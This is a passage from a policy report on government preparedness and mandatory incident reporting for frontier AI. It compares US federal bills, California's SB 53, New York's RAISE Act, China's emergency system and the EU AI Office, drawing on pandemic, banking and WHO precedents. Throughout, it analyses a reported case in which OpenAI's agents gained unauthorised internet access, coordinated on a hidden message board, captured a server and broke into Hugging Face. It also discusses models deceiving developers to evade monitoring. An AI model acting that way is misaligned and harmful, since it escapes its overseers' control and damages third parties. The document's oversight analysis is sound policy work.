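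None of the congressional bills described so far would create an office mainly for planning and drills. In an April 2026 column for The Progressive, a student complained that no proposed law dealt with the moment a crisis hits. The AI Kill Switch Act, which followed in July, would put the secretary of homeland security in charge of ordering companies to take emergency action, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). But Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that all three officials would gain authority to give orders, which would leave more room for each to wait for the others.

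Nathaniel Moran, one of the bill's two sponsors, has also introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act. It would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and give the department 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). If both bills passed, Commerce would receive the warnings, but Homeland Security would have the power to order a shutdown. A preparedness office could write the procedure for sending reports from Commerce to Homeland Security, including on weekends.

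The closest existing home for the office is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop points out. The June forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised it and tasked it with monitoring AI progress. The same draft's transparency and auditing rules would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. An expiry date makes sense for rules about a technology that changes this fast, but less sense for an office whose staff are supposed to remember the plan.

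### China's four phases

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Under the country's Emergency Response Law, officials handle any emergency in four phases. They first try to prevent it and prepare for it, then watch for early signs, then contain the harm and rescue people, and finally rebuild. They have used this sequence for natural disasters, severe accidents and disease outbreaks. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

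The details are in guidelines that TC260, a national standards committee, issued in September 2025 for companies offering generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what a company should do in each phase. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

This approach has advantages. Chinese companies already have a severity scale, while the American agencies are still planning one. The officials who would run a response know the four phases from other disasters. The arrangement doesn't depend on one small new office keeping its staff. A general system also suits the "whole-system" emergencies that worried the UK Covid-19 Inquiry.

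But the system covers AI less thoroughly than earthquakes. Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. They want regulators to make frontier developers test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to specific safeguards at specific thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a voluntary framework of this kind in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk.

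Early in 2026 Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict it in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand its user and delete emails and important data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a separate warning, and an industry alliance published security advice. But the danger was fairly ordinary, so the case is little guide to who would decide what to do if an agent escaped its developer's control.

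### The pandemic office

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy in December 2022, through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, to coordinate federal preparations for biological threats and the response to new ones. It opened in summer 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a retired major general. In Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* (2025), Nikki Romanik, who led the office with Friedrichs, recalls that the office ran the domestic responses to mpox, Marburg virus and bird flu, and mapped government spending on vaccines, tests and treatments. Its staff also wrote a playbook for outbreaks.

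While the office was still growing, Trump told *Time* magazine that he would probably disband it if he won a second term, according to Axios' *Report urges sustained U.S. biodefense buildup* (2024). He did not need to ask Congress, and the law is still in force even though the office's staff have left. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* (2026) gives a lower figure for the office's peak size than Romanik does.

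| Date | Staff | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 (NOTUS) or more than 20 (Think Global Health) | The office is at full strength |
| January 2025 | 6 | Trump takes office |
| End of June 2025 | 0 | The last of the six has left |
| July 2026 | 1 | Sara Brenner arrives on loan from the health department |
| December 2026 | Unclear | Brenner has a new job as acting head of the FDA |

Accounts differ on whether the office had a director in early 2025. NOTUS reports that the administration appointed Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead it. Romanik writes that Parker was never appointed to the post and ran the biosecurity team at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff for foreign and security policy, until he resigned in July 2025. On either account, the White House had no senior official responsible for pandemics by August.

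The White House told NOTUS that the NSC and two other councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. The office's playbook had gone to the NSC, but former officials did not know whether anyone was following it. American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group, filed freedom of information requests in July 2026 to find out which plans the government was using. Some work stopped, including new rules for research that could make pathogens more harmful. Trump ordered the rules in 2025 with deadlines of up to 180 days, and they were still unfinished in July 2026. A former official blamed constant turnover among the people responsible.

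Brenner's appointment that month looked like a revival of the pandemic office, prompted by a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. On 30 November the health secretary named her acting commissioner of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). It is unclear whether she was still running the office by then, or whether anyone runs it now.

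### Whether closing an office matters

Americans had already debated this question over pandemic preparedness. During the West African Ebola epidemic, President Obama appointed a response coordinator only in October 2014, nearly seven months after laboratories confirmed the first cases. In 2016 his administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence within the National Security Council, partly so that the next president would not have to improvise. The first Trump administration dissolved it in May 2018 and moved its remaining staff into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

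In March 2020 Beth Cameron, the first head of the health directorate, argued in the *Washington Post* that closing it had contributed to the slow response to COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper a few days later that the NSC had become bloated, that the merger put overlapping work under one official, and that experts on biological threats had stayed. Both had a professional interest in the answer. It is hard to name a decision in February 2020 that the old directorate would certainly have changed. It might have noticed sooner that the CDC's test kits were failing, but it could not have approved another laboratory's test.

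*Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, offers firmer evidence from three outbreaks, and much of it favours the sceptics. It indicates that agencies can start a response without a central office telling them to. In 2026 the pandemic office was empty, and at first no NSC official was in charge of the response. The United States still announced funding four days after laboratories confirmed the outbreak. The CDC opened its emergency operations centre after two days, compared with 110 days in 2014 and ten months in the outbreak that began in 2018.

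That speed was probably due partly to the WHO, which declared an emergency two days after the outbreak was confirmed in 2026, compared with months in 2014 and almost a year in the 2018 outbreak. Sending money early is also easier than getting departments to work together for a year, and KFF warns that the lack of a coordinating mechanism could hurt the response if the outbreak lasts. Friedrichs told NOTUS in May 2026 that the cuts had left the White House without anyone who could lead a response.

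The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) takes the most sensible position in this dispute. It argues that reorganising doesn't necessarily reduce preparedness, and that a separate pandemic office had split pandemics from the rest of biodefence. The damage came from having fewer people. As many as 30 White House staff worked on biological security at the end of the Biden administration, and at times afterwards nobody worked on it exclusively. By that standard, the staff losses of 2025 reduced preparedness, while the 2018 merger was just a debatable reorganisation.

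### The Office of Financial Research

Congress had given an earlier office much stronger protection. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to supply FSOC, the council of financial regulators, with data and analysis. The Senate must confirm its director, who serves a six-year term. A levy on large financial firms pays for the office, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. It can subpoena data from financial companies. The director must testify to Congress every year about threats to financial stability, and no other official may require the testimony to be approved first.

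These protections had limited effect. The Senate did not confirm the first director, Richard Berner, until January 2013, and he left at the end of 2017, a year before his term was due to end. The office then had no confirmed director until 2019. In 2018 the Treasury cut the office's budget by about a quarter and laid off about 40 people. The levy protected the office's income against cuts by Congress, but it could not prevent these cuts because the Treasury has a large say in how much the office spends.

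But the office survived and kept its legal powers. In 2024 it used them to start requiring daily reports on a large part of the repo market, where financial firms borrow overnight against government bonds and other securities. Regulators had previously had little data on that part of the market. The office had run a pilot survey of it in 2015, so closing the gap took nine years, which is slow for financial data and would be far too slow for AI. Even so, an office that has shrunk can recover more easily than one that has lost all its people, because someone still remembers what was left unfinished.

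### Keeping the staff as well as the statute

The pandemic office and the Office of Financial Research show that a statute protects an office's existence much better than its strength. A president who dislikes an office can avoid a public fight over repeal by leaving the director's position vacant and waiting for the staff to leave.

A fixed term for the director, the most familiar remedy, would stop the post from changing hands automatically at each election, but it would not stop a director from resigning and may not prevent a dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from being fired at will. Courts might give more leeway to an AI office that only gave advice, but that is too uncertain to rely on. A default successor would probably help more. For example, the law could pass the director's duties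 to a named career official if the post stayed vacant for 60 days.

The office would be easier to fund than to staff. Twenty people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $5 million a year, or $1 million from each of five frontier developers. A levy of that kind would keep the office out of annual budget fights, though the statute would need to include a formula for the levy to avoid the fate of the Office of Financial Research. But funding would not guarantee staff. ABC News' *CDC's new director is pressed to do something about its zombie programs* (2026) describes several CDC programmes that had funding from Congress but no staff to run them. A statute could set a minimum number of permanent employees as well as a budget.

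The office can't report to Congress if it has no staff. An outside body, such as the GAO, should therefore tell Congress each year whether the AI office has a director, how many people work there and when it last held a drill. Committees would still have to care about the findings, but they would not have to rely on the press to learn of a vacancy.

A law can give an office staff more easily than it can give it influence. A policy report republished by The Republic of Agora (2026) recommends a White House biopreparedness office with authority to integrate the budgets of federal biopreparedness programmes, which would also give Congress a single plan for biodefence spending. Departments are more likely to respond to an office that affects their budgets. But the office would be part of the NSC, which a president can quickly reorganise, as the health directorate of 2016 shows. The Atlantic Council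 similarly wants the national security adviser to take charge of biodefence. An office close to the president has more influence while the president is interested, but loses more of its staff than a departmental office would when that interest fades. For early warning, a departmental office seems better, provided the law gives its director the right to brief the national security adviser directly.

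### The office and the two sample warnings

In principle, the office would do reasonably well at receiving warnings, because its staff would ask for them as well as wait for them. How far developers would have to answer depends on whether Congress gave the office a subpoena power like that of the Office of Financial Research. Assessment is the office's main job, but Wasil and colleagues set no deadline for it, so a statute would need to add one. The office could not order any action and could only alert someone with the power to do so. To make it answerable, it would need to keep a written record of each warning, with the reasons for escalating or dropping it. Its durability is doubtful for the reasons above.

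With OpenAI's agents, monthly interviews might have caught what a reporting rule would miss. A team at OpenAI had seen the message board and the agents' unauthorised internet access around 26 May. In June, an interviewer could have asked whether any agent had reached the internet without permission since the last visit. An engineer could have answered without having to judge whether the matter was serious enough to report. If the interviewer had spoken to the right team and the engineer had felt free to reply, the answer would have reached the government a month before the break-in.

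The capture of the server on 5 July could have triggered a plan the office had already written. The office could have alerted the secretary of homeland security that day, and the secretary could perhaps have used the Kill Switch Act to order that the test stay off. But the plan would have gone unused unless OpenAI had a legal duty to tell the office. After Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the office could have sent a prepared message asking every frontier developer to check its logs for matching activity within 24 hours. OpenAI found the match on 20 July, so this might have saved three days.

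The trend warning suits a preparedness office better than an incident does, because forecasting is part of the job and nothing has to go wrong first. The office could work backwards from a level of capability for which the government must be ready. If that level is a time horizon of *H* hours and preparations take *m* months, then at a doubling every 3.6 months work has to begin when the horizon reaches

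*H* × 2^(−*m*/3.6)

Suppose the office wants a tested plan in place before AI can complete a month of skilled work (about 160 hours), and needs six months to write, agree and rehearse it. Under the formula, the office would start when AI can complete tasks of about 50 hours. ErnestScribbler put the measurement error at a factor of 2.3, so a cautious office would start at about 22 hours. Recent models have already passed that point, as they can finish tasks of about a working week.

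The calculation is easy once someone has chosen the 160 hours, but there is no agreed scientific basis for that number or any other. An office that set the level too low would spend its first years rehearsing for emergencies that did not happen, and fewer people might be willing to attend the next drill.

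## Mandatory reporting to one recipient in California and New York

A preparedness office would depend on companies for information and might have no power to require it. California and New York have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to one named state office. Illinois has also enacted incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But state officials concluded that the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) writes in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

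### Which incidents count in California

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
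- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not during a test meant to provoke such deception

The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, the same as in the July FRONTIER Act. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 deaths, according to a 2025 California State Assembly analysis.

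Only SB 53's deception clause can produce an early warning. The other three clauses apply only after somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. The FRONTIER Act's list is almost the same, but it does not require an injury when somebody steals weights or a developer loses control of a model. Deleting the few words in SB 53 that require an injury in those cases would therefore bring in many more warnings.

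Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours but can report it to any suitable authority, such as the police. Cal OES may therefore be the last to learn of the most urgent incidents. SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a 72-hour deadline and required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, points out that SB 53 has neither requirement.

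Members of the public can also report incidents confidentially through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a serious danger or a violation of the law. Late changes to the bill removed this protection for contractors, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. A company's report, an urgent call and an employee's warning about the same model could therefore go to three different offices, none of which has a duty to combine them.

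SB 53 requires the largest companies to give any employee who anonymously raises a concern internally a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done in response. People who send warnings to the state have no right to a reply.

A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The late changes cut that maximum from $10 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but SB 53 sets no penalty if they don't.

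### What Cal OES must do with a report

Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers, though the law sets no deadline, and "may review" reports from the public. It may pass reports to the governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Once a year, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, in the state's register of agency reports, lists a due date for every year to 2038.

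Cal OES has no further duty to act on a report, and SB 53 gives it no power to do so. It cannot use the law to demand more information, order a company to stop a test or make anyone explain a decision. SB 53's opening findings describe reporting as a way for the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses almost the same sentence but keeps only "monitor", which describes both laws more accurately.

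California did act against OpenAI, but through a different office and after the company had disclosed the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had served a subpoena by early October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Lawsuits may make companies more careful, but they can't stop an agent that is already loose.

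Cal OES also has a poor record with reports that the law already requires. Since 1993 it has had to review the response to every declared disaster, and it now has 180 days to do so. Since 2017 it has completed six of these reviews, out of more than 100 due, according to Margolis in *Why California is years late on mandated disaster reports*. The review of the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, came out about seven years later. In 2019, state auditors reported that the office's own project manager said it had never finished a review on time. They also described a possible effect of the delays. During two fires in 2017, officials sent crucial evacuation messages only in English, and Butte County did the same in the Camp Fire a year later, with no state review of the 2017 fires to learn from.

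Some of the reasons for the delays could also apply to AI. Local agencies were slow to share information, the staff who wrote the reviews were also responding to new disasters, and officials were unsure when the 180 days began. But an annual summary of AI incidents should be far easier to write, and Cal OES has added staff since the audit. It has also hired someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to SB 53. The guide lists how to triage information about incidents among the choices California has to make at the start. Triage requires someone who understands AI and is free on the day a report arrives, which may be during fire season.

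On 18 November the Newsom administration recommended a stronger law, with wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, the stage at which its own agents escaped. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that such a rule might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the next governor and the Legislature will decide whether to adopt the administration's recommendations.

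### New York's 72 hours

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators rewrote it in early 2026 to resemble SB 53, and it lists the same incidents. It differs mainly in its reporting details, which are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
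| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing an incident, or from having good reason to believe in one |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours, to any suitable authority | 24 hours, to any suitable authority |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
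| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| If the developer follows an approved federal rule instead | The state need not get a copy of the report | The state must get a copy at the same time |

New York's deadline is better because it is much shorter and a company cannot postpone it by delaying its formal conclusion that an incident occurred. The rule on copies may be just as important. If Cal OES approves a federal reporting system as equivalent, developers could stop reporting to California, while New York would still hear about every case.

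In New York, the reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Its parent department has relevant experience, because it supervises banks and insurers and has required them since 2017 to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must pay DIGIT's costs and must register before they build or operate a frontier model in the state. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). But the state announced the office's first full-time employee only in September, as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. The attorney general has set up a separate unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE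 Act* (2026).

DIGIT's duties after a report arrives are hardly stronger than those of Cal OES. It must review the report, with no deadline, and consider sending it to the attorney general, but it cannot halt a model. Unlike Cal OES, it has broad authority to write rules, and the 2026 amendments specifically let it consider new reporting requirements, such as a duty to describe what happened after an incident. Requiring companies to report near-misses would be harder, because the act defines "incident" and a company could argue in court that DIGIT had rewritten the definition.

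In the debate over New York's rules, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that a threshold based on computing power misses the danger from AI agents. It proposes considering how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would give regulators more authority over model development, require independent audits and possibly limit companies' computing power.

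With three states collecting confidential reports, each could end up with only part of the evidence. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could reduce this problem by sharing its reports with other states over a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

### A coordinator for dangerous capabilities

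Neither state law specifies who should deal with the danger that a report describes. Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and colleagues addressed this question in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). A dual-use capability is one that can do serious harm as well as good, such as skill at finding software flaws. The paper's proposal borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who discover a flaw report it privately so the software's maker can fix it before criminals find out.

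Under one proposal, "finders" would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a federal coordinator. A finder could be a developer, an outside evaluator or a government tester. The coordinator would decide which reports matter and pass them to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to reduce the danger. For instance, if an evaluator found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the coordinator might alert the health department, the model's developer and the firms that sell synthetic DNA. Congress or the president would choose lead agencies for groups of defenders in advance, so the coordinator would know whom to contact.

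This design would catch more than the state laws do, because it would cover capabilities that nobody has misused yet and accept reports from sources other than developers. But it could easily fail at the handover if the coordinator forwards a warning and considers the job done, while the agency that receives it files it as background information. One fix would be to keep every serious report open, with the coordinator responsible for it, until a named agency accepts it in writing.

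### Suspicious activity reports

Since 1996, American banks have reported suspected crimes to a single recipient, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. A bank that suspects money laundering, fraud or certain other crimes must file a suspicious activity report, normally within 30 days. The bank must not tell the customer, and federal law protects it from civil lawsuits over the report. Investigators across the country can search FinCEN's database.

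FinCEN received about 4.6 million of these reports in the 2023 fiscal year. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 400 people a year, and FinCEN has only around 300 employees. Most reports therefore stay in the database until an investigator searches for a name or an account.

The GAO surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their investigative staff had used bank reports, including routine reports of large cash transactions, between 2015 and 2018. But when the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks about their filings in 2017, the median bank had received follow-up inquiries from law enforcement on about 4% of its suspicious activity reports. The two findings are compatible, since an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank. Both describe an archive that helps solve crimes people already suspect, whereas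 an early warning system has to draw attention to dangers nobody is looking for yet.

Before 2008, the same archive contained a real early warning. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, reports of suspected mortgage fraud grew 20-fold between 1996 and 2005, then more than doubled again by 2009. FinCEN published a study of the increase in November 2006. Chris Swecker, who ran the FBI's criminal division, had already warned publicly in September 2004 that mortgage fraud could become an epidemic.

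The FBI's response was small. It had moved many agents to counterterrorism after 2001, and in 2007 it had about 120 working on mortgage fraud. Banks filed more than 50,000 mortgage fraud reports that year, or over 400 per agent. The reports also missed part of the market, because non-bank mortgage lenders did not have to file them until 2012.

Each of these reports was an incident warning, but together they formed a trend warning. The FBI could investigate individual borrowers and brokers, while the Federal Reserve could tighten lending standards for everyone. No rule required the Fed to respond when FinCEN's totals kept doubling. A response might not have prevented the financial crisis, since fraud was only one of its causes, but it would have given regulators a reason to examine the loans several years earlier.

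### The International Health Regulations

For outbreaks, the single recipient is the World Health Organization. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must be able to assess an urgent health event within 48 hours, using four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
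4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must report a few diseases, including smallpox, whatever the answers. An AI law could copy this approach, because the questions are about how bad an event might become, while most of SB 53's categories require an injury first. The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources, and ask a government to verify them. The government must then give at least a first reply within 24 hours.

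The system worked like this at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic:

- 31 December 2019: Wuhan's health authority posts a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases, and the WHO finds it online.
- 1 January 2020: the WHO asks China for information.
- 3 January: Chinese officials give the WHO details of 44 cases.
- 13 January: Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
- 20 January: Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people.
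- 22 and 23 January: the WHO's emergency committee meets, disagrees and does not recommend declaring an emergency.
- 30 January: the committee meets again, and the WHO's director-general declares an emergency.

The declaration came 30 days after the first public sign. The Independent Panel concluded that the WHO could have declared an emergency on 22 January, eight days earlier. But those eight days would have helped only if governments had used them better than they used February.

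The regulations also contain an explanation rule that works in the opposite direction from act or explain. A country that goes beyond the WHO's advice and significantly disrupts international travel or trade must give the WHO its health reasons within 48 hours, while a country that does nothing to prepare doesn't have to explain itself. The rule sensibly aims to stop governments from punishing countries that report outbreaks, but in early 2020 it meant that governments had to do more paperwork to restrict travel or trade as a precaution than to delay.

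Amendments to the regulations came into force on 19 September 2025. They create a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to have a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. It should therefore be clearer who in each government receives a warning from the WHO. But governments can still choose their own response, and the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

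### Too many reports, too few, and the fear of lawsuits

Reporting rules can produce more reports than anyone can use. A bank may pay a heavy fine for missing a suspicious transaction but is rarely penalized for reporting an innocent one, so it reports when in doubt, which bankers call defensive filing. AI companies would have the same incentive under a broad law with large penalties. California's SB 53 is far from producing too many reports, because only a few companies train models large enough for it to cover, and its definition of a reportable incident excludes most of what goes wrong at them. A broader law could let companies report minor events in a monthly batch and require prompt, separate reports only for serious ones.

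Missing reports are the greater danger at present. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own disclosures. Developers decide whether an event fits the legal definition, and California's deadline starts only when they discover it. They also cannot watch what happens to models that anyone can download. Matias and Zhang point to University of Toronto research from June 2026, which showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If somebody released such a worm, the developer might know no more about it than anyone else. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that supply and use AI. The WHO first learned of the Wuhan cases from a website, and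 its experience suggests a simpler addition, which is to let the recipient investigate public sources and demand a reply from the company concerned.

Anyone asked to report an incident also needs some confidence that an honest report won't do them serious harm. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days Britain, the European Union and the United States had restricted travel from the region. An AI company might worry more about lawsuits. SB 53 exempts a company's reports from public records requests but does not protect the company from being sued, and Cal OES may pass the reports to other state agencies. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI gives cautious company lawyers another reason to read the definition of an incident narrowly.

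The protection that banks have is only a partial answer, because banks report on their customers and AI developers would report on themselves. American aviation has a closer equivalent. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A state could similarly promise not to use a prompt report as evidence when it seeks a penalty, while leaving the company liable for any harm it caused. Full immunity, which companies might prefer, would weaken their reason to prevent incidents.

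### Applying the state laws to the two warnings

The best feature of the state laws is that they require developers to report incidents, so a developer that hides a reportable incident breaks the law. But the duty to report covers very few events. Both laws require a review but set no date for it. Neither gives the receiving office any power to stop a developer or requires it to explain why it did nothing about a particular report. Because they are statutes, the laws should stay in force after the governors who signed them leave office. The main threat is that Congress could override them, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done.

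The text of SB 53 explains California's conclusion about Hugging Face. Nobody died or was hurt, nobody stole a model's weights, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the deception clause might have applied, because OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board, but that clause requires both deception aimed at the developer and a materially greater catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act would have led to the same result, because its definition is identical.

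If the definition had not required an injury and OpenAI had recognised an incident on 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. If the 15 days had instead started with the capture of the server on 5 July, the deadline would have fallen on 20 July, the day OpenAI worked out on its own what had happened. New York's deadline would have been 30 June or 8 July, both before the first compromise of Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. DIGIT could then have passed the report to federal officials or the state's attorney general, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to keep the agents switched off.

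The doubling trend is not an incident under either law. The summaries of risk from internal use might contain some evidence of it, but nobody has to combine them, as is also the case under the July FRONTIER Act. California's annual report needs to cover only incidents. California's Department of Technology must review recent developments in AI every year, but only to recommend whether to update the legal definitions of a frontier model and its developer.

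New York's annual report must include anything DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so DIGIT could use it to warn about the trend. The first report is due in January 2028. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 13 times as long by then as they were when METR published its findings in November 2026.

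## The EU's AI Office and its expert alerts

In the European Union (EU), incident reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that enforces the 2024 EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office can fine a company or have its model taken off the market, whereas the offices that receive incident reports in California and New York cannot stop a developer.

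Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require corrective measures and impose fines. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, that is €900 million. In California or New York, the maximum fine for a first failure to report is $1 million. But the Act rarely requires the Commission to use its powers.

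### Reports from companies

Article 55 of the Act covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must report serious incidents involving these models, and possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*.

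The exact deadlines come from a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

| What the incident led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

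After the first report, the company sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The report must include any related patterns the company has noticed, such as data on near misses, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. A near miss on its own does not start any of the four deadlines.

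The Code recognises that evidence is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company realises it has had a serious incident. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces this part of the Code, therefore has companies keep track of relevant information beforehand. Scattered evidence was also a problem for OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack.

Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission (2025) kept the two duties apart in its draft guidance. Article 73 reports go to national authorities within 15 days in ordinary cases, 10 days if someone may have died, and two days for the most disruptive incidents, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's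 *CHAPTER IX*. The AI Office has no such deadline after an Article 55 report, even one about an escaped agent.

The stricter duty applies to little for now because amendments adopted in 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments also made the AI Office the supervisor of many AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model. They did not change the Commission's powers to question developers, test models and request changes.

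### An alert, step by step

The AI Office can also receive warnings from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed in June 2026 for two years. They cannot work for an AI developer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how they can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that the AI Office must evaluate.

Suppose some members believe that a newly released model can guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid.

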